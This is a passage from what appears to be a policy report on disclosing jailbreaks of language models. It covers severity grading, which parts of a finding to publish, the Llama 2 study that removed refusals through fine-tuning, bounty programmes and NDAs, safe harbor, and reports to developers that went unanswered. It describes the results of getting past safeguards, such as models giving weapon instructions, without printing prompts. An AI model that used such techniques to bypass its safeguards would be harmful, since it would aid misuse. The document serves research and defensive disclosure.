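Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports about their own models, often by rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and that a finding in one company's top category might hardly interest another. They also think developers have a reason to grade low, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, and the two write that even these companies, which listen to its findings, dispute how severe they are.

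The report that led to Fable 5's suspension shows how much can depend on one judgement about severity. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak was minor. A few days before Anthropic published these results, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the severity was still contested.

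Anthropic's comparison is the right kind of evidence. Because the company named the models, anyone with the original report could repeat the comparison, but few people had the report. Anthropic adds that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but that assessment is of the safeguards in general and doesn't establish how serious this finding was.

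The floor rule only partly protects against lenient grading. It stops a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but the developer can still choose low scores, and a single zero for capability gain reduces the whole grade to CJS-0. A sceptical reader of a CJS grade should look most closely at the capability gain score and at the tools and models the developer used for comparison.

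Developers should still be involved in grading, because they can quickly test a technique against their full set of safeguards and know whether their account monitoring would have noticed the attack. Researchers can be biased too, since a severe finding brings them more prestige, and often more money, than a minor one. An outside grader would help guard against both exaggeration and complacency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that developers may keep grading reports for now, but want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports using a rubric that all the leading developers have helped write. CNAS proposes giving the government a role in assessing severity and matching the response to it.

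Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS framework and want developers to adopt similar frameworks for other catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for chemical and biological findings, but participants cannot see the grading rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a finding qualifies as severe, and suggest drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER.

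Publishing a biological rubric in full would carry its own risk, because misusers could learn what to ask for from a ranked list of the most dangerous answers a model could give. Bostrom described this as an attention hazard. But a developer can publish the levels and general criteria and show the scored examples only to vetted graders. Gopal and colleagues made a similar compromise with their redacted diagram.

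The CJS axes would also need changes to suit biology. A model's output can be a working cyberattack in itself, so ease of weaponization can reasonably cover only skill with language models. Someone with a correct protocol for making a virus still needs materials and laboratory work, and a biological scale would have to account for both. A low score for breadth should also do little to reduce the grade of a jailbreak that unlocks help with only one pathogen, if that pathogen could cause a pandemic.

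## Choosing which parts to publish

A severity grade covers a whole finding, but researchers can usually publish only part of it. They can report that they removed a model's safeguards without sharing the altered model, or describe the idea behind a jailbreak without printing the prompts.

### What each part is good for

| Part | What a reader can check with it | What a misuser gains from it |
|---|---|---|
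| That a weakness exists | Nothing directly, but developers know to look for it | A reason to look for it too |
| Cost and success rate | How the attack compares with others | Knowing whether the attack is worth trying |
| General idea | Whether the result is plausible | A direction to work in, which may be enough for an expert |
| Test questions | How often any available model refuses them | A list of dangerous topics, but no answers |
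| Exact method | The reported result, by repeating the work | Fewer failed attempts |
| Training data | Whether the result depends on unusual examples | Less preparation, plus any harmful answers in the data |
| Code | Mistakes in how the researchers ran the experiment | An attack that people without the skill to build it can run |
| Altered model | Every reported figure, directly | A working model with no effort |

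A jailbreak involves no training data or altered model, so a jailbreak paper has fewer parts to publish or withhold. The exact prompt can be the entire attack, because someone who wants to misuse it may only have to copy it. The main choice is therefore whether to print the prompts.

Researchers can apply the decision rule to each part separately, counting only the risk and benefit it adds to what is already public. As an invented example, suppose a successful misuse would do 1,000 units of harm. Publishing the cost and success rate raises a misuser's chance of success by half a percentage point, which adds a risk of 5, against a benefit of 40. Publishing the exact method raises the chance by another ten points, which adds a risk of 100, against a benefit of 30. Researchers who judged the two parts together would compare a risk of 105 with a benefit of 70 and publish neither. If they judged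 each part separately, they would publish the cost and success rate and withhold only the method.

Publishing one part can also make withholding another less useful. Once the exact method is public, a competent programmer can write the code, so withholding the code protects mainly against people who can't. AI agents may soon remove even that protection by writing the code for them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) is about turning jailbreak papers into runnable attacks so that researchers can compare them fairly. It notes that general-purpose agents often fail at this because the results depend on subtle choices that papers leave out. A team that publishes its full method but keeps its code private is therefore relying on agents continuing to fail.

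Researchers cannot take back what they publish, so when the estimated benefit and harm of publishing a part are close, they have a reason to withhold it at first, since they can still release it later.

### The Llama 2 study

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) explained what they held back and why in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, the formal paper on the Llama 2 study that forum readers argued about. They used a single graphics processor to remove the refusals of three sizes of Llama 2 and of Mixtral, another open-weight model. They spent less than $200 in total on producing the training data and renting the hardware.

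To measure the effect, the team assembled 783 harmful questions in seven categories. The largest Llama 2 model refused 744 of them (95%) before it was altered and 5 (0.6%) afterward. The altered model scored one percentage point higher than the original on each of two tests of general ability, so fine-tuning had removed the refusals without making the model noticeably less capable.

Lermen and colleagues divided the risks of their work into two categories:

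- **Direct misuse** means that somebody obtains the altered model and uses it to do harm. The team did not release the weights, and took standard security precautions against theft.
- **Misuse via replication** means that somebody repeats the work and misuses the resulting model. The team withheld its training data and the exact method.

They published the cost, the refusal rates and the general training technique, which was already popular for ordinary purposes. They offered the test questions on request. In the forum post announcing the study, they wrote that the basic concept, cost and results were enough to make the point convincingly, though they admitted they might inspire others to try the same thing.

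Whether that was enough depends on what they were trying to prove, which was mainly that safety training does not prevent misuse once a developer releases a model's weights. Meta had described its safety training for Llama 2 in detail without discussing this threat, and it had the staff to test the claim itself. Two other teams had reported similar results, so readers did not have to rely on one group's word.

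The published parts are weaker evidence that the altered model was useful to someone who wanted to misuse it, because a refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that simple success rates exaggerate an attack's effect when the model stops refusing but gives little useful information. Lermen and colleagues printed several of the model's harmful answers, under a content warning, to illustrate the potential for misuse, but readers can't tell how typical a few selected answers are. The model's scores for general ability are better evidence, and publishing them carries almost no risk.

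Sharing the test questions lets outsiders check whether the original Llama 2, which is public, refuses 95% of them, but nobody outside the team can check the 0.6% figure without the altered model. The original model's rate is worth checking because the forum post had given a lower figure, 618 refusals out of 783, or 79%. The conclusion holds either way, since both versions of the study put the altered model's refusals below 1%.

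Withholding the other parts probably did not protect much. Uncensored versions of Llama 2 were already available, although the team found that they refused slightly more often than its own version. Keeping the training data private would not have delayed a skilled person for long either. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that researchers have needed fewer than 100 examples to undo even protections designed to resist fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by contrast, later included 51 harmful training requests with compliant answers.

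But withholding these parts also did the team little harm. Its paper appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* still cited it in November 2026. It's reasonable to leave out a part that adds little risk if it adds even less benefit.

### How later papers made the same choice

Researchers often announce such decisions without explaining them. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 computer security papers, of which 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. It found that the papers rarely made the deeper ethical considerations clear. Four recent papers on AI safeguards do give reasons, of varying quality.

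*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a new class of attack that defeated leading safeguards on hosted models. The team left out significant details of the method and released neither the attack prompts nor the code. It expects that reproducing the attack on a real system would take substantial research. The team published the rest to alert defenders to this class of attack, including those who protect AI systems against problems other than jailbreaks. The two companies whose systems it attacked had already reproduced the result with the institute's help, so the missing details did not stop them from working on a defence.

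*ADVERSA* (2026) tested hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author named the general strategies that worked, all of them already in the literature, but withheld the exact prompts and the descriptions of two of the harmful objectives, reasoning that precise wording could help misusers without a comparable benefit to research. The author also did not notify the companies before publication, because the study had found no new technical vulnerability. These decisions are a little hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help misusers enough to be worth withholding, it should also help developers adjust their filters, and sending it to them privately would have added almost no risk.

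*Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces the text of an existing jailbreak because the researchers were analysing its language and could not make their argument without quoting it. They reasoned that publication would help security researchers more than misusers, because jailbreaks circulate freely among enthusiasts but get little study elsewhere. They also named the jailbreak's creator, who publicly takes credit for it. Printing a prompt that is already widely available adds little risk. The analysis might add more, because it relates the jailbreak to research on how people coerce each other. The researchers considered whether that link could make similar jailbreaks more effective, and judged that it was more likely to help defenders.

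*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) released its work on safeguard removal as open source. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The paper answered no and explained, "Work is open-source and we are not the police." This misses the point, because the question is about what the researchers themselves release. The paper could have argued that the removal technique was already public and that altered models were plentiful. That defence might well have been sufficient, but it would have required an estimate of the added risk.

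### Results that compare models

Comparative results can be sensitive even if a paper contains no attack. Maple and colleagues faced this problem with the jailbreak benchmark of MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. They tried 12 known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models and reported results for 11 of the jailbreaks. The test used 264 harmful requests, split equally among 11 kinds of harm. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbroken versions.

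Maple and colleagues published their general methods, the categories of attack, the scoring rules and an overall grade for each model. They withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks, partly to avoid helping people misuse models. They also worried that developers might train their models on published prompts, which would raise scores without making the models more robust. Because of this second concern, even a harmless test set can be worth keeping private.

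They also withheld figures showing how each model performed on each kind of harm. Such figures can create the attention hazard that Bostrom described. They do not expect ever to publish anything more detailed on weapons capable of indiscriminate killing than results pooled across all the models. They expect to publish individual models' results on child sexual exploitation in a later version, after child-safety experts advised them that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

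They will do that only once they can give margins of error. Their automated scoring still made too many mistakes, and 24 requests per kind of harm was a small sample. A wrong ranking could harm a developer's reputation or lead users to trust an unsafe model, so inaccuracy is a reason to withhold a result even when the risk of misuse is low.

Maple and colleagues judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm, because they could not take anything back once it was public. This standard can be much stricter than the decision rule. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that publishing a result has a 99% chance of causing a harm of 10 and a 1% chance of causing a harm of 10,000. The expected harm is about 110, so a benefit of 500 justifies publication under the decision rule. Under the worst-case standard, the benefit would have to exceed 10,000. The stricter standard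 makes sense for pandemics and other irreversible catastrophes, but researchers who applied it to ordinary fraud would withhold a great deal of useful work.

### What withholding costs

Other researchers can find mistakes in a study only if they have enough information about it, as Qi and colleagues did when they retested defences against tampering. Claims about successful attacks need the same scrutiny. Maple and colleagues found that the AI models they used as judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, which makes an attack look more successful than it was. Readers can't detect this error if they have only the attack's final success rate.

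Withholding also makes it easier for a developer to dismiss the finding. The developer can say that the researchers scored the answers badly or tested an outdated version, and outsiders can't tell who is right. For example, few people could check the competing accounts of the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. The UK institute avoided much of this problem by having the affected companies reproduce its attack. That works when a developer cooperates, but the public still has to rely on the researchers and the developer.

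Maple and colleagues want independent reviewers to have access to the evidence. They suggest confidential appendices, secure archives and timestamped submissions, which can help settle disputes and establish who found something first without making the attack public. Researchers would have to record the exact model version, settings, prompts and every answer from the start, because a reviewer cannot reconstruct an experiment on a hosted model after the company has replaced it.

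Offering material on request is simpler, but it favours people with connections. *ADVERSA* offers summaries of the withheld objectives to "verified AI safety researchers", so someone has to decide who qualifies. Researchers at famous universities can usually prove they qualify more easily than students or independent researchers. Lermen's paper lists him as unaffiliated, so a rule requiring an institutional address could have excluded the person who led the Llama 2 study. MLCommons makes its evidence available to authorised auditors and researchers, but a member organisation carried out the only outside review of its attacks that Maple and colleagues mention.

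Sharing material on request also works only if someone is there to answer. A forum reader asked Lermen's team whether it planned to release its test questions, since the team had pointed out serious limitations in the public alternative. The questions were less risky than the altered model and more useful to other researchers, so they were a good candidate for wider release. A team that prefers to screen requests could at least publish its criteria and ask another organisation to hold a copy.

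Withholding details can also attract publicity. Landymore, in *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, reported on an Italian team that kept its jailbreak prompts private. Readers learned that the attack worked and roughly what kind of attack it was, but they could not examine the evidence. It was still worth withholding the prompts from people who would simply have copied them, but the publicity probably reduced the protection.

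### What the conferences require

Conferences want results that others can reproduce, but they also expect authors to limit harm. Under the NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics, authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. They should also put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse and, if they expose a vulnerability in a system, follow its owner's disclosure procedures. The code gives no guidance for cases where the information needed for reproduction is itself dangerous. In its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS also requires each dataset submission to include machine-readable information about how the dataset was created, its limitations and its intended use.

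For its 2027 security symposium, USENIX requires an appendix that lists the code, data and models behind a paper, or explains why the authors cannot provide them. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release something publicly. Where possible, authors must still give the material to the reviewers, who have to keep it confidential. This is a good compromise because somebody independent can check the work before publication. But the reviewers' access ends there, and later readers have to trust that the reviewers checked carefully.

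USENIX has shifted somewhat towards openness. It required an ethics appendix in 2026, but for 2027 it only strongly encourages one, while the appendix on sharing remains compulsory. The organisers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. ACM CCS, another security conference, based its 2026 ethics guidance on USENIX's earlier policy.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is stricter about ethics and more relaxed about sharing. For 2027, every author must fill in an ethics field, and anyone who presents a new kind of attack should discuss in detail whether and how it could be used for harm. A research ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag and can recommend rejection. The symposium strongly encourages authors to share their code and data but does not require it. Authors must disclose vulnerabilities by the deadline for answering reviewers, unless the chairs allow more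 time.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences on language technology, asks authors about the risks of their work. It suggests restricting access to models and presenting defences alongside attacks. It also asks for the settings of each experiment, which could include part of an exact method, but authors may answer no if they explain why. ICML required a statement of broader impact in 2026, but let authors whose work raised no unusual concerns use a standard two-sentence text. A researcher who has found a way to remove safeguards should not use that standard text. ICML warns that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review.

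ICML also began publishing the original submission of each accepted paper, including supplementary material, alongside the final version. If reviewers persuade the authors to remove a dangerous detail, readers can still find it in the original. ICLR makes all submissions to its 2027 conference public, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and does not delete them. Authors can show code only to reviewers and the organisers handling the paper by posting a restricted link during the discussion period, but code attached to the submission becomes public with the paper. At both conferences, researchers must therefore choose what to withhold before they submit.

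## Reporting a finding to the developer

Researchers who withhold part of a finding from the public can still give the developer all of it. The terms for reporting depend on the company and on the kind of harm the jailbreak unlocks. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude can earn up to $35,000, but has to agree to stay silent about it. For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic accepts reports from anyone, pays nothing and lets the finder publish. Several other developers have no programme for jailbreaks.

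Formal processes for paying outsiders who find safety flaws in a chatbot's answers are recent. No technology company had one in August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks and gave participants access to a safeguard system it had not yet deployed. OpenAI (2025) opened an invitation-only programme the following July, offering $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions.

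### What each company offers

The table compares the routes open to an outsider, using terms the companies published between February 2025 and July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are the source for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and for the conditions of Anthropic's cyber channel. "NDA" stands for non-disclosure agreement, and a dash means the company has no jailbreak programme to which the question applies.

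| Developer and route | Jailbreaks covered | Payment | NDA | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, closed bounty | Universal, biological | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Cyber, in Claude Fable 5 | None | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal, biological | None offered | None mentioned | No rule given |
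| Anthropic, email | Any | None offered | None mentioned | No clear rule |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | $50,000, or less for partial success | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, feedback buttons and a legal form | No programme | – | – | – |
| Meta | No programme | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, email | No programme | – | – | – |

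The two paid bounties cover only biology, according to the companies' own pages, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher who gets a model to explain a chemical weapon may therefore have a very serious finding that neither bounty covers.

### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes how the biological bounty works. A researcher applies through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, and signs an NDA if accepted. Anthropic then gives the researcher a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same filters as its most advanced public model. The researcher looks for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to the questions. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and has sole discretion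 over how much to pay.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell others that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose the questions, the models they tested, the details of the filters or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely, so it can write a paper about a jailbreak that the participant who found it can't disclose without permission.

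The published terms make no exception for jailbreaks that a participant found before joining. A researcher who joins to report an existing finding should assume that it becomes confidential too.

The cyber channel also runs on HackerOne. Anthropic announced it together with its draft severity scale. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, and the finder may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

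Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does. The US government had suspended access to Fable 5 over a reported cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic urgently needed to show that it could handle such reports. That explanation fits the timing, but a difference between the two fields could also justify more secrecy for biology. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the finding loses much of its value once someone fixes the flaw, whereas correct instructions for making a pathogen can stay dangerous for years. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the jailbreak secret once the filters block it, since the technique may have nothing to do with biology.

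Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher who isn't accepted onto a bounty, or won't sign the NDA, has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely. This is overstated for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* links to a form where anyone can submit a universal biological jailbreak. The company also invites reports of jailbreaks by email.

These routes offer researchers few guarantees. The page with the form doesn't mention payment, a time limit for replying or a right to publish. Anthropic has also given out two email addresses for reporting jailbreaks, one in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 and another in the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, and an outsider can't tell whether both reach the same team.

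### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI ran its biological bounty as a series of separate campaigns until 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all five test questions with a single prompt, from a new chat and without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience.

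With a fixed set of questions, participants know exactly what counts as success. But a jailbreak that gets four answers out of five earns only what OpenAI chooses to pay for a partial success, even though four answers could be very useful to someone misusing the model. Under the April terms, only the first winner received the full reward, so a researcher who came second could have spent weeks on the work, lost the right to publish it and received nothing.

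OpenAI also launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. SecurityWeek reports that it runs on the platform Bugcrowd and largely follows the rules of the company's security bounty. It covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI (2026) says jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms. It may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

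A cyber jailbreak of an OpenAI model therefore qualifies for neither of these bounties, unless OpenAI is running a campaign on the subject or makes an exception.

### Why some companies leave jailbreaks out

Google excludes jailbreaks because of the long-term work needed to fix them, and OpenAI's condition about discrete remedies rests on a similar idea. If someone reports that a website leaks passwords, an engineer can close the leak and the job is finished. But a jailbreak report is often one more example of a general weakness, and blocking it may leave many variants that still work. A company that paid for each variant could spend a lot sorting reports and make its model hardly any safer.

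The finding of tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models supports Google here. A developer in that position needs better safeguards more than another report. Reports are more useful to a developer whose safeguards already stop most attacks, because each success then reveals something it probably didn't know. FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 fit this pattern. The models from Google and SpaceXAI were easy to jailbreak, while those from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks, resisted attack. The bounties may have helped strengthen those safeguards, or the companies may have started bounties because they were already investing in safeguards.

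Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) take a position between Google and its critics. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports on a joint blog post by Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI. They broadly welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties, and thought such programmes could encourage responsible disclosure and help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. They were discussing programmes that collect reports from outsiders, and they left open how public those programmes should be, although the magazine's headline refers to support for "public disclosure".

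The two agencies also attached conditions. A developer should have good basic security, and should look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders to find more. The programme needs a clear scope. Staff should be able to track and reproduce each report, for instance through unique reference numbers and tools for sharing a conversation. They warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

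These conditions allow a developer with weak safeguards to postpone a bounty, as Google might argue, but the developer still needs a usable way for people to report severe findings in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two mechanisms that Google relies on. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which sends no acknowledgement and doesn't let the user track the report. The other is a form for content that is illegal in the user's country, and Google says it may not act on what is submitted. Neither has a place to describe a jailbreak, so a person who has found a universal one can only report individual answers.

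While a company does long-term work on safeguards, it can still take quicker steps, such as blocking the known version of a jailbreak and looking for accounts already using it. Google's argument therefore works much better against paying for every jailbreak than against accepting reports of the worst ones.

Public ratings of the companies are little help in judging this difference. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The grade covers much more than how a company handles outside reports.

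### Whether confidentiality terms suppress findings

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the NDAs for the two biological bounties, unlike an embargo, have no end date, so participants must stay silent even after the company fixes the jailbreak. If the same technique works on another company's model, it is legally unclear whether they may say so. The NDAs also keep governments and the public from finding out how often the safeguards fail or how long fixes take.

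The terms may also put good researchers off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when they may not get paid. Most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one user with a close interest in the subject wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". These comments can't establish how many capable people stay away, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim only that some may.

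The bounty pages offer little defence of these terms. Anthropic says on its page that the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality. Still, there is a reasonable case for the NDA, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of it. If a participant published a jailbreak before the company had fixed it, malicious users could copy it at once. The test questions also need protection because they show which biological topics the company considers most dangerous, and anyone who had them could tailor a jailbreak to them. Finally, the company is paying people to extract detailed answers about biological threats, so it has good reason to control where those answers go.

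All of this can justify strict secrecy about the questions and answers and temporary secrecy about the jailbreak, but not permanent secrecy about a jailbreak that no longer works. In the earlier invented example of a universal jailbreak, publication after the fix added a risk of 60 and brought a benefit of 100, so an NDA that prevents publication forever would deprive society of a net benefit of 40. An embargo that ended with the fix would have given the same protection while the danger was high.

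A better argument for long silence is that fixes are often incomplete. Suppose the jailbreak still works on other companies' models and lets a misuser cause a harm of 500 instead of 100. Publishing it still raises a misuser's chances by 0.60, so the added risk is 0.60 × 500 = 300, three times the benefit. The finder should then keep quiet in public. But the harm will fall only if somebody warns the other companies, and the finder is best placed to do that.

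Anthropic's terms on reporting a flaw to other developers are hard to reconcile. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers conventional security flaws, the company asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. A participant in the biological bounty who did the same could breach the NDA.

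Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the protection. The parties would still need to agree on how general a description has to be, because a reader with a capable AI agent may be able to work out the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want programmes to stay open all year, as both biological bounties now do.

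Developers have their own reasons to offer terms that researchers will accept. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. An honest but frustrated one might publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products as an example of what can happen when a company overreaches with legal threats or goes back on its commitments.

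### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbor

A jailbreak researcher can get into trouble before reporting anything. Asking a model for harmful answers usually breaches the developer's usage policy, whatever the purpose. The developer can close the researcher's account and could also sue. It is unclear whether getting past a model's safeguards could count as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking.

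Many companies offer safe harbor for conventional security research. Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action against people who, in its sole judgement, make a good-faith effort to follow its disclosure policy. But the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic says it welcomes reports of jailbreaks, yet it doesn't clearly protect the testing needed to find them. Its promise to acknowledge reports within three business days is part of the same policy, so it may not apply to jailbreaks either. The safe harbor also covers only legal action, so it doesn't rule out a ban.

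The newer rules of Anthropic's security bounty, from May 2026, contain nearly the same promise and also place jailbreaks out of scope. HackerOne records whether each programme has an "AI safe harbor" that protects participants. The entry for Anthropic's security bounty is blank, which may only mean that nobody filled it in.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to offer good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against losing their accounts.

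The technical safe harbor is harder to provide. A researcher testing for biological misuse and a real misuser may type the same questions, so an automatic system that exempts the researcher will often exempt the misuser too. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Advance vetting is safer for the public, but it favours people at institutions, and many jailbreakers don't belong to one. An appeal is open to everyone but may take weeks, during which the researcher can't work.

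Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended its legal promise to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft. Anthropic gives participants in its biological bounty a model they have permission to attack. This resembles a technical safe harbor, but it covers only people who sign the NDA.

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

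American law offers researchers less protection. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy helps someone who finds a flaw in a company's servers, but it isn't clear that a chatbot's harmful answer counts as a security flaw. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on breaking digital locks.

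### Reports that go unanswered

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, using the email address the company gives for problems with its models. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers. One, with the dangerous parts redacted, showed that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

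A researcher who reports a jailbreak and gets no reply doesn't know whether the company has fixed it, is still working on it or never read the message. Publishing after a few weeks could expose a jailbreak that still works, while waiting longer could achieve nothing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may be one reason developers don't reply. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's risks could help people who sue it for negligence. They also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, although it later retreated from that position. The testimony is evidence that at least one developer worries about liability, but it doesn't establish why anyone ignored a particular report. Ignoring an email also leaves it on record, and an unanswered warning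 could look worse in court than one the company had investigated. It is at least as plausible that developers have too few staff to answer the reports they receive.

Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), published in July, described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major language models. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an item on a Greek technology site with the byline "newsbot", reported his complaint about Anthropic. He says that two of his seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude, and that Anthropic marked both as resolved after he reported them. A few days before the company's stock market listing in November, he says, he tried one again with exactly the same prompts, and it worked. He says that Anthropic did not answer his reports about this.

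The jailbreak was well known by then. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) had listed it as affecting several companies' services and recorded that vendors had changed those services in response.

The complaint gives only the researcher's account, and much depends on how often the prompts worked in November. If a fix reduces a jailbreak's success rate to one attempt in 50, someone who makes 50 attempts still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic could then reasonably call the problem resolved even though the researcher could truthfully say that the same prompts still worked. The fix may also have worked on one model but been missing from a later one. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations cheaply by running the reported prompts many times on its current models. Before each release,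 any developer could automatically run the same test with every jailbreak that outsiders have reported.

The case also falls outside Anthropic's biological bounty, public form and cyber channel. According to iGuRu.gr, the seven jailbreaks got models to give instructions for making firebombs and methamphetamine, and advice on enriching uranium for weapons. A report on these subjects would have to go by email, the route for which Anthropic makes the fewest promises.

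Well-connected researchers do only somewhat better. FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, tests some developers' models before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even these developers decide on their own when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act. The two have often needed to contact someone they knew on the right team to get attention for a finding, which most outsiders can't do.

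A researcher without such contacts can at least make a report harder to overlook. The message should name the exact model and version, say how many attempts were made and how many succeeded, and ask for a reply by a specific date. If the developer doesn't reply, the researcher can take the finding to an intermediary such as CERT/CC, which has handled jailbreaks before and can contact several developers at once.

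## Coordinating several developers and setting a publication date

One jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and each company fixes its own at its own speed, so the first company to describe the technique publicly can expose the others. If the researcher warns only one company, the others may never hear about the jailbreak. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

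The finder therefore has to notify everyone affected. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

### Setting an embargo

The researcher first has to work out which developers to tell. Trying the technique a few times on each leading model will often show which ones it works on. Someone who reported the jailbreak through a company's paid bounty may also need that company's consent before warning anyone else.

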